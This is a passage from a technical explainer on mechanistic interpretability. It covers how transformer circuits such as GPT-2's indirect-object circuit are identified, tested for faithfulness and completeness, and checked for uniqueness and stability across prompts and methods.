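A mediation result may not transfer either. The gates mediate detection for the tested model and prompts, but the model might use a different route on another prompt. To support the claim that a steering vector acts on a real variable in the model, Joshi and colleagues want evidence that the vector works across different kinds of input, affects little else, and combines properly with the model's other computations. There is good evidence that the register edit combines properly, because the model applied the next move to the edited state, whichever move it was. The behavioural tests may be enough for someone who only needs a vector to work on a fixed and well-tested set of inputs.

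## What makes a set of components a circuit

A circuit claim covers the whole path from input to output, not just the one chosen part of the model that a mediation test examines. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are terms in the computation, such as the outputs of attention heads, and whose edges are the routes by which one term affects another. They define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The subgraph alone doesn't explain the behaviour, so a full circuit claim also specifies what the connected components compute together.

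A list of components with large patching effects doesn't show how they connect or what each one computes. Munigety, for example, patched every attention head in GPT-2 small at the last token of sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had large positive scores and one had a large negative score, which he describes as recovering the known circuit for the task. The four heads do belong to that circuit, but it contains 22 others, nine of which act at earlier tokens, so patching at the last token can't detect them. The scores also don't show what each head does. Munigety calls the head with the negative score a backup head, but Wang and colleagues found that it makes the right name less likely in normal runs.

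Patching single components can also fail to reveal connections, even when a researcher tries both denoising and noising. Suppose the input $x$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and compare two models.

- In the chain model, A copies $x$, B copies A, and the output is $(B + x)/2$.
- In the parallel model, A and B both copy $x$, and the output is $(A + B)/2$.

Patching A changes the output by 0.5 in both models, in either direction, and so does patching B. But A affects the output only through B in the chain model, and has no connection with B in the parallel model. To distinguish the models, the researcher has to patch the connection instead of the component, by giving B the new value of A while anything else that reads A still receives the old one. The output then changes by 0.5 in the chain model and by 0 in the parallel model.

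### Path patching and the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed this idea into path patching, a method for testing whether a head $h$ directly affects some receiver $r$, such as the query of a later head (the vector that helps determine which tokens the head attends to).

1. They run the original prompt and a new prompt with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
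2. They run the original prompt again with the output of $h$ taken from the new prompt. Every other attention head keeps its original output, so the change can't travel through those heads. They record the value that $r$ would now have.
3. They run the original prompt once more, setting $r$ to the recorded value and letting everything after it respond. The change in the logit difference measures how much the connection from $h$ to $r$ matters.

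The MLPs between $h$ and $r$ recompute in step 2, so a "direct" connection here is one that doesn't pass through another attention head.

They worked backwards from the output. They used path patching from each head to the logits to identify the name mover heads and negative name mover heads. They then used path patching from each earlier head to the name movers' queries to identify four S-inhibition heads, and traced the inputs of those heads in the same way. The table lists the resulting head types, with positions from the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

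| Type | Number | Acts at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | "went" | Record that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | Produce a similar signal by attending to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | last token | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
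| Name mover heads | 3 | last token | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | last token | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | last token | Copy the name if the name movers fail |

The proposed computation is to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues tested parts of this computation separately from the connections between components. For instance, they took the vector at a name's position and calculated what a name mover would write if it attended only to that name. That name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

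They also tested what information travels along the connections. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with the opposite name order. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore seem to send the position of the repeated name, not the name itself.

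If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence repeating the right name into the middle of the prompt, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but it still tests the proposed computation on new inputs, where it could have failed.

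The circuit is also incomplete. It contains only attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs intact when they tested it. The model still performed well when they ablated any one MLP after the first, but it could not do the task when they ablated all of them, and they did not work out what the MLPs contribute.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ a circuit, and let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference after mean-ablating every node outside $C$. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the nodes in a set $K$.

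Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the whole model, so this gap should be small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|.$$

A small gap rules out a circuit that lacks something essential to the task. It doesn't rule out a circuit that has missed a second route to the same answer. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same nodes. For every subset $K$ of $C$, this score should be small:

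$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

Minimality rules out passengers. For every node $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other nodes in the circuit such that removing $v$ after $K$ makes a large difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|.$$

The earlier OR model shows why a circuit needs all three. Its output is $A \text{ OR } B$, both components are 1 on the task, and ablating a component sets it to 0. We now add a third component, D, that does nothing.

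| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Worst completeness score | Minimality score of the weakest node |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. The circuit with only A fails on completeness, because removing A leaves the circuit with an output of 0 while the model still gets 1 from B. The minimality test needs the set $K$ because A and B are redundant. Removing only A from the circuit of A and B changes nothing, but removing A once B is gone changes the output from 1 to 0. No choice of $K$ gives D a score above 0.

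The indirect object circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46 out of 3.56, so it reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference. It met the minimality criterion in that every head made a difference of at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of $K$, which is a low bar. It did worse on completeness. Removing random sets of heads, or all the heads of one type, gave small incompleteness scores, but when Wang and colleagues searched for bad cases by adding one node at a time to $K$, they found sets with scores up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads of several types and had no obvious interpretation.

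A smaller version of the circuit shows that a faithful circuit can be incomplete. Leaving out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few of the less clear-cut early heads gave a circuit of 13 heads that was at least as faithful as the full one. Tests that removed whole types of heads then showed that this smaller circuit was incomplete. Someone who had measured only faithfulness would have had no reason to look for the other 13 heads.

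### The ablation method is part of the claim

The 87% figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices behind such a figure: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what value to substitute, which tokens to ablate at, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

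Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect object circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised its score. Ablating at every token lowered it, as did using values from single prompts instead of averages. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others below 0%. Ablating edges at specific tokens best matches the original hypothesis, and it gave a median score well over 100%. In that test the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it must lack something that normally weakens this preference.

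A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how results are averaged across prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, while averaging the two separate percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. By the first calculation, a circuit can be 100% faithful on average without being faithful on any single prompt. Wang and colleagues used that calculation for their circuit, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gives the same circuit substantially higher scores. Its scores varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

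Miller and colleagues argue that the correct circuit depends on the ablation method. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so that method leaves the connection out of the circuit. Replacing it with zeros removes the position information, so the connection is included. An earlier comparison had marked three automatic search methods as wrong for missing such connections, but its answer key assumed zeros while the searches used values from other inputs, or approximations to that. With a matching answer key and searches adapted to score connections, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

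The ablation method helps define the task a circuit must perform. For the sentence about Mary and John, under zero ablation the circuit must make the model output a name, while under mean ablation over similar sentences it must choose between names. A faithfulness score is therefore ambiguous unless the ablation method is given, and scores from different methods are not comparable.

### What benchmarks measure

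Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, responded by fixing many of these choices. Each prompt comes with set alternatives that supply the replacement values, so every method faces the same task. The score compares the circuit with an empty circuit $\emptyset$, in which everything is ablated:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

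where $m$ is the logit difference. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the model.

MIB doesn't score one circuit per method. It takes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and calculates two areas. If $C_k$ is the circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the edges, these are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

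The first, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), improves when the circuit includes components that help with the task. The second, the circuit–model distance (CMD), improves when the circuit matches the model more closely, which can mean including components that hurt performance. Its best value is 0. If $f$ were 0.8 over half the range of sizes and 1.2 over the other half, the CPR would be 1, a good score, but the CMD would be 0.2. The excess over 100% that Miller and colleagues found would improve the CPR and worsen the CMD.

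Random circuits, used as a baseline, had CMD scores of about 0.7. The best methods scored far lower (lower is better), and many of them use attribution patching, which estimates each edge's effect from a gradient instead of running the model once per edge. A refined version, which averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, had CMD scores from 0.00 to 0.22 across the tasks and models.

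Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the indirect object task, so that they could check which edges each method ranks highly. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a true edge above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. The refined method scored 0.71. A simpler version that used mean ablation scored 0.78, even though its circuits matched GPT-2 much less closely (a CMD of 0.28, compared with 0.03). Patching every edge exactly did best on GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02, but scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, below chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave it too few examples, and that testing edges one at a time predicts joint effects badly. The comparison is loose because the models are different, but it suggests that a method that produces more faithful circuits is not necessarily better at finding the right edges.

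### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests a subgraph but not the explanation of what it does. If two researchers propose circuits with the same heads and edges, the circuits get the same score even if one researcher says that a head transmits a name and the other says that it transmits a position. Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test the explanation as well. The method replaces each activation with one that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

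1. The researcher states what information each component's output depends on. For example, the S-inhibition heads might depend only on whether the repeated name came first or second.
2. They replace those heads' outputs with outputs from a random prompt that agrees on this information but may differ in everything else.
3. They do the same for the inputs of those heads, working back through the circuit. Anything that the explanation treats as irrelevant can take its value from any prompt.
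4. They measure how much of the model's performance survives.

Wang and colleagues ran something like step 2 for this example. They replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from sentences that had the same name order but random names, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. Position therefore accounts for much of the signal, but the identity of the repeated name also matters.

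Full causal scrubbing is demanding because one component can feed several others, and the explanation may allow a different replacement along each route. Miller and colleagues describe how the method splits the model into all its paths from input to output. They left it out of their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. GPT-2 small has 24 sublayers, and each path can go through or around each of them, which gives about 17 million paths before counting separate heads and tokens.

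A vague explanation also passes easily. If the researcher says only that a head's output depends on the whole prompt, the only permitted replacement comes from an identical prompt, so nothing changes. Passing is strong evidence only when the explanation allows replacements that differ greatly from the originals.

### Causal abstraction

A more ambitious test compares the model with a proposed algorithm. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm with some part of the model's activations. If the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model, swapping a variable's value between two runs of the algorithm should have the same effect as swapping the matching activations between two runs of the model. These swaps are called interchange interventions.

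Mueller and colleagues give the example of a proposed algorithm for addition that adds the last digits, stores whether to carry a 1, and uses that stored value when adding the first digits.

1. The base input is 17 + 25. The algorithm stores a carry of 1 and outputs 42.
2. The donor input is 30 + 47, for which the carry is 0.
3. In the algorithm, the researcher runs 17 + 25 with the donor's carry. The output is 32.
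4. In the model, they run 17 + 25 with the matching activations from the run on 30 + 47, and check whether the model also outputs 32.

An answer of 32 is informative because it is wrong for both sums. A patch that copied the donor's answer would give 77, and one that had no effect would leave the answer at 42. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree.

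The results depended heavily on the variable. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues proposed that models first find the position of the right answer and then retrieve its letter. In Gemma-2-2B, a subspace for the position reached 96% accuracy at the best layer. For the carry in addition, no method exceeded 66% in Llama-3.1-8B, and the Gemma results were at chance. The failure could mean that the models don't add this way, or that the methods tested the wrong location or form for the carry.

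Success can also be misleading, because the search usually learns which part of the activations to swap, and a learned subspace can work through a route that the model does not normally use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more general problem. Before swapping, researchers transform the activations with an alignment map, a function meant to separate the variables from one another. The map is normally linear, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require that. The paper proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then under mild assumptions any algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to distinguish every input, and that every output is reachable from each layer.

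The proof works because the map can carry out the algorithm itself, regardless of how the network solves the task. If a layer's activations identify the input, a powerful enough map can look up what the algorithm would output for that input after the swap, then return activations that make the network produce that output.

Their experiments show that this problem arises in practice. They tested Pythia models against an algorithm for the indirect object task whose only variable stores the order of the names. A flexible non-linear map reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model they tested, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after training, and their accuracy rose along with the model's own performance.

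Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting, although their experiments measured accuracy on separate test data. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the triviality but assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, which seems false for some concepts. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow. A partial remedy is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model. If the untrained copy scores as well, the result is evidence about the map, not about what the model learned.

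### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are an attempt to trace connections between features instead of heads. Ameisen and colleagues developed a prominent version in 2025, and Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, explain and extend the method. It starts by replacing the MLPs, whose nonlinear computations make influence hard to trace, with transcoders:

$$\text{MLP}_\ell(h) \approx \sum_i f_{\ell,i}\, d_{\ell,i} + b_\ell,$$

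where $f_{\ell,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_{\ell,i}$ the direction it writes. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads the stream at one layer can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. With attention patterns held at their values for one prompt, the effect of one feature on a later one becomes a matter of multiplication and addition. The graph shows these effects as weighted edges, leading from the input through the features to the logit of the next token.

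The edges are exact only for the replacement model. Suppose two properties of the input nearly always occur together, and the original MLP uses one of them while the transcoder uses the other. The transcoder predicts the MLP's output well, but the graph shows an edge that the original model doesn't have. The graph also leaves out whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct, and it doesn't show why a head attends to particular positions, because the attention patterns are fixed in advance.

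An edge is therefore a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, a researcher can subtract the earlier feature's contribution from the original model's activations, let the original MLPs and attention heads respond, and check whether the later feature changes by about the predicted amount. Measuring only the model's output could show that the earlier feature affects the output, but not that the effect passes through this edge.

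Palit and colleagues used ablations to test groups of features. They built one graph leading to the next token and another leading to a probe for a concept, such as toxicity. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the features found only in the toxicity graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Ablating the features found only in the token graph changed the next token every time but barely affected the probe. The separation was less clean for truthfulness. Ablating the features from the truthfulness graph changed the token in 25% of cases in Gemma, and in Llama-3.2-1B it had almost no effect on the probe. These results support the choice of features for some concepts, but ablating a whole group at once does not test the edges between its features.

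### Controls on donors and heads

Even a direct test of a circuit needs controls, because patching many heads at once can disturb the model in ways unrelated to the proposed computation. For example, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studies a circuit that infers a rule from examples. Wessel gave models sequences of arbitrary words in which the third word repeated either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Earlier work had proposed a circuit with three stages: abstraction heads turn the words into something like variables, induction heads predict which variable comes next, and retrieval heads recover the word it stands for.

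The models often fail when the prompt contains only one example. Wessel took the outputs of the circuit's heads from a donor prompt with ten examples and patched them into prompts with one example or none. As one control, she patched the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. As another, she used a donor prompt that followed the same rule but shared no words with the target prompt. The table gives percent accuracy on the ABA pattern.

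| Model and examples in the prompt | No patch | Whole circuit | Random heads | Induction heads only | Induction heads, donor with other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, none | 1.0 | 56.0 | 0.5 | 31.0 | 23.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, one | 16.5 | 87.5 | 9.0 | 70.5 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one | 59.5 | 94.5 | 66.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, one | 27.0 | 95.5 | 30.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 |

The random heads show that the improvement is specific to the circuit. In Llama, however, they also raised accuracy, from 59.5% to 66.5%, so the circuit's 94.5% should be compared with the higher figure. The donor with other words tests what the induction heads transmit, because its outputs would be useless if the heads carried only particular words. In Llama, its outputs worked as well as the matching donor's, which fits the claim that these heads carry an abstract rule. In Gemma and Qwen, part of the benefit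 depended on the words.

Wessel also tested how the stages connect by adding a function vector for the rule to Gemma, with no examples in the prompt. This raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. Ablating the retrieval heads as well lowered accuracy to 13%, so the vector's effect depends on them. Ablating the induction heads instead lowered accuracy to 65% for the ABA pattern and did not change it for ABB, as expected if the vector largely replaces the induction heads' output.

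Other parts of the argument are weaker. Patching only the retrieval heads raised Gemma's accuracy with one example to 67%, compared with the 99% it gets with ten examples. Wessel argues that the gap must come from missing work by the earlier stages, because accuracy would have reached 99% if the retrieval heads simply inserted the answer. But the unpatched heads were still processing a prompt with one example, and they might have counteracted the inserted answer. These experiments also don't measure the circuit's faithfulness, because none of them runs it with the rest of the model ablated.

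### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that treating a high score on the tests above as proof of a circuit confuses validation with identification. Validation shows that a description agrees with the results of an experiment. Identification requires reasons to think that those results single out the proposed mechanism, and these reasons always rest on assumptions. A faithful circuit is consistent with the model's behaviour, but several other circuits might be too.

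Circuit claims based on patching rest on the assumptions that the circuit includes every route that matters, that patching doesn't activate a dormant route, and that the chosen metric captures the behaviour. Claims based on causal abstraction rest on the assumption that the search found a real correspondence rather than one the optimiser created. The usual scores don't test these assumptions. For example, a patch can have a large effect through a dormant route, and a flexible map can reach perfect accuracy on an untrained model.

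Lin and Liu propose that researchers follow a practice from econometrics. They want researchers to say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

To show the need for this, Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. By their count, none had a full test that could falsify an assumption, though three had a partial one. Five papers treated a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, three did so partly, and two, both about how methods fail, kept them separate.

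The audit is limited evidence because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them all. Some of the coding also looks harsh. Lin and Liu say that Wang and colleagues never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways, but the completeness test is designed to detect them, and Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of that test. Lin and Liu also say that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but Wang and colleagues tested every head in the model and included 26 in the circuit.

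In a larger audit of 30 papers, two coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any paper, but an abstract could hardly contain one, so this is weak evidence about the full papers. The audit also found that 19 or 26 papers used validation scores in place of identification, depending on how it resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders agreed only weakly on how much each paper disclosed.

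The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, and the indirect object circuit shows what disclosure would add. Completeness scores of up to 3.09 cast doubt on the assumption that the circuit includes every route that matters. The assumption that interventions don't switch on other routes is doubtful for ablations of the name movers, because the backup heads respond. The assumption about the metric holds only for a narrow version of the task, since the logit difference doesn't measure how the model decides to output a name at all. With these assumptions stated, the claim would be that the 26 heads account for most of the model's choice between two names in these sentence templates, with the MLPs intact and under one method of ablation.

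## Whether a circuit is unique and stable

A circuit might pass every test in the last section without being unique, because many other circuits might pass them too. Separately, a circuit is stable if a search for circuits keeps returning it when the researcher changes something that shouldn't matter.

A circuit can be unique or stable without being both. In the OR model, where A and B both copy the input, a search that always tries to discard B first would return A every time. That result is stable but not unique, because B would have done equally well. A model might also have only one good circuit while a noisy search returns a different poor one on every run.

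Stability also comes in four kinds, and evidence for one says little about the others.

| Stability across | What the researcher changes |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The sample of prompts, with the same task and templates |
| Wordings | How the prompts phrase the task |
| Analysis settings | The search method, replacement values, metric or cut-off |
| Models and training runs | The model's weights |

Studies usually compare two circuits by the overlap between their sets of edges, $E_1$ and $E_2$:

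$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, divides the number of edges two circuits share by the total number of distinct edges in the two circuits. Two 100-edge circuits that share 50 edges therefore score 50/150, or 0.33, rather than 0.5. Differences in size also lower the score, so a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge circuit scores only 0.1.

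### Two sufficient pathways

Some tests can't separate the candidate circuits even with unlimited data, so vague evidence is not the only source of non-uniqueness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves this for the OR model. The input $X$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The candidate circuits are $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$, $\{A, B\}$ and the empty circuit, and testing a candidate means setting every component outside it to 0.

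On normal runs, all three non-empty candidates reproduce the model's output perfectly, while the empty circuit is wrong with probability $p$. Preferring the circuit with the fewest components among these three rules out $\{A, B\}$, the only candidate that contains both pathways, and leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tied. Swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged, so any preference that treats the two components alike must rate $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ equally.

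Interventions on single components distinguish between circuits that otherwise fit equally well. If a circuit leaves out a component, intervening on that component doesn't change the circuit's output. The table shows the outputs when $X = 0$.

| | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\{A\}$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $\{B\}$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\{A, B\}$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

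Only $\{A, B\}$ matches the model in every column, and it also matches when $X = 1$. Wang and colleagues' completeness test works for the same reason.

Adding interventions can only shrink the set of circuits that match the model exactly. If several circuits remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set instead of one arbitrary member. The interventions to add are obvious in the OR model. In a large network, however, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and nobody has a general way to find the interventions that separate them.

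Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks trained to compute simple Boolean functions and small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match one network under causal abstraction. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network. Requiring both faithfulness and minimality still left many incompatible circuits. Exhaustive listing is impossible in a language model, so researchers have to search for alternative explanations.

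### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, designed a search that looks for alternatives deliberately. They study sheaves, which are subgraphs that perform a task alone with every other edge set to zero. Their search learns which edges to keep by minimising

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{task}} + a\,L_{\text{size}} + b\,L_{\text{rest}} + c\,L_{\text{reuse}},$$

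where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights that the researchers choose.

The first two terms reward good performance and few edges. The third requires the model to fail at the task without the sheaf, which is a different criterion from Wang and colleagues' completeness. The last term penalises any edge that an earlier sheaf used.

For the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small, the search found two sheaves, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. Both chose the right name on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other sets of prompts, pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and accuracy was at least 91.3%.

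These overlaps are twice what chance would produce, despite a penalty for sharing edges. Chen and colleagues describe them as close to chance, but their graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, so two random sets of those sizes would share only about 46. Across 20 runs for the same task, 11 edges appeared in every sheaf, whereas chance would leave none. With only those 11 edges, the model still chose the right name more than 90% of the time.

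The shared edges also seem to be needed. Removing the first sheaf from the model lowered accuracy to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges were still in place. In the OR model, B still works after A is removed, but removing one sheaf apparently disables the other, so the sheaves are not independent routes to the answer.

Chen and colleagues reply that even the shared core isn't essential. They reduced it to a path of three edges, from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. This path alone reached 86.7% accuracy. Deleting any one of its edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but deleting any two lowered it to about 31%. This drop is puzzling because the edges form a single path, and cutting a path twice should do little more damage than cutting it once.

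Head 7 in layer 10 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to. One possible explanation for how it does the task alone is that the three-edge path gives it no information about where to attend, so it attends roughly evenly. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If so, we can learn little about how the intact model gets the right answer from how the path gets it.

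When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three edges, their search no longer found a sheaf with accuracy above 80%. It succeeded when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each half separately. But the new sheaves may perform an easier task, because the right name always comes in the same position within each half, and a sheaf could choose by position without detecting which name is repeated.

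Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge adds a contribution to the output, different sets of edges can have nearly the same total, just as 1 + 4 equals 2 + 3. The number of possible sets grows so quickly with model size that such coincidences become unavoidable, and small differences in the total don't change the answer if the right name leads by a clear margin. The argument assumes that contributions add approximately linearly. It also covers only which sets of edges would be enough to produce the answer, and a set can be enough without being a distinct mechanism that the model uses.

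The experiments show that a task can have more than one faithful, sparse circuit. They are weaker evidence that these circuits share no common core.

### Alternative groups of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of a small group of neurons instead of relying on a search. He used questions that require two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate fact is that the main character is Simba. For each question, he chose 12 MLP neurons and patched in their values from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate one, in this case Simba.

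In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer for 28 of 32 questions. Patching 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets of the 12 neurons and looked for two that shared no neurons but could each change the answer.

| Model | Questions where the full group changed the answer | Of these, questions with two disjoint sufficient subsets |
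|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Disjoint sets of neurons that have the same effect aren't necessarily different mechanisms. Suppose each of 12 neurons shifts the logit difference by 1 towards the wrong answer. If the right answer leads by 4, any five neurons can reverse the preference, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If it leads by 7, eight neurons are needed, and any two sets of eight must overlap, even though each neuron does the same thing as before.

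Yavuz's results are consistent with this. The effects of the subsets were roughly additive. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, and the questions with large leads may differ in other ways. Even so, a count of alternative groups is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the original lead.

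### Stability across inputs

Most circuit searches start from the effect of patching one edge, which varies a good deal between prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation and traced its effect on the final circuit. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: indirect object identification (the task with Mary and John), subject–verb agreement, and choosing a year later than a given year.

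They first computed the exact noising effect of every edge on every pair of prompts. This was affordable only for GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They summarised each edge by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its effects divided by the size of their average:

$$\text{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{|\mu|}.$$

An edge's estimated effect often varied by about half its average size. With attribution patching, a faster method that estimates effects from gradients, it often varied by more than its average size.

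A CV of 0.5 describes variation between single prompts, and an average over many prompts is much more precise. Over 100 independent prompts, the standard error would be 5% of the average, or 10% if the CV were 1. Using a cut-off to turn these averages into a circuit can still magnify the errors. If the cut-off is 0.100 and an edge's true average is 0.101, a small error can exclude the edge. If a model has many edges near the cut-off, very similar averages will produce different circuits.

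Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped the original dataset, sampling its prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, and repeated the whole search on each. They also ran the search on freshly generated prompts and on paraphrases. The table averages the results over models and tasks. "Error" is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the model's.

| Change to the prompts | Overlap between circuits | Error |
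|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| Freshly generated | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes formed separate clusters, which suggests that the search was switching between distinct solutions.

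Resampled prompts gave less stable circuits than fresh ones, which is strange because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing a fresh sample. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than its individual edges, but fresh prompts should introduce sampling noise too. Differences between the datasets, such as their size, may partly explain the result. The row for paraphrases isn't fully comparable either, since it leaves out subject–verb agreement.

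A circuit that disagrees with the model on 44% of prompts doesn't explain the model's behaviour, so finding several such circuits doesn't establish that several good ones exist. The study does show that the circuit searches are unstable. Edge effects vary across prompts, gradient estimates add noise, and selecting edges can amplify both. Méloux and colleagues leave measuring each source's contribution to future work.

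### Stability across wordings

The overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts suggests that many edges remain when the wording changes. Yavuz found that effects within his groups of neurons also changed little with rewording. He kept each group fixed and measured the effect of every subset on rephrased versions of the same question. The ranking of the subsets barely changed, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98.

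Patching the groups reduced the right answer's lead by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size on their own questions, but by only 0.09 to 0.18 times on other two-step questions. The groups are therefore stable across wordings of one question but are not a general mechanism for combining two facts.

Rewording a prompt can also change the model's computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the task with Mary and John, and that these circuits formed families corresponding to different prompt templates. Averaging over templates could therefore produce a circuit that fits none of them well. A researcher who finds low overlap between circuits should check for such families before treating the variation as noise.

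### Stability across analysis settings

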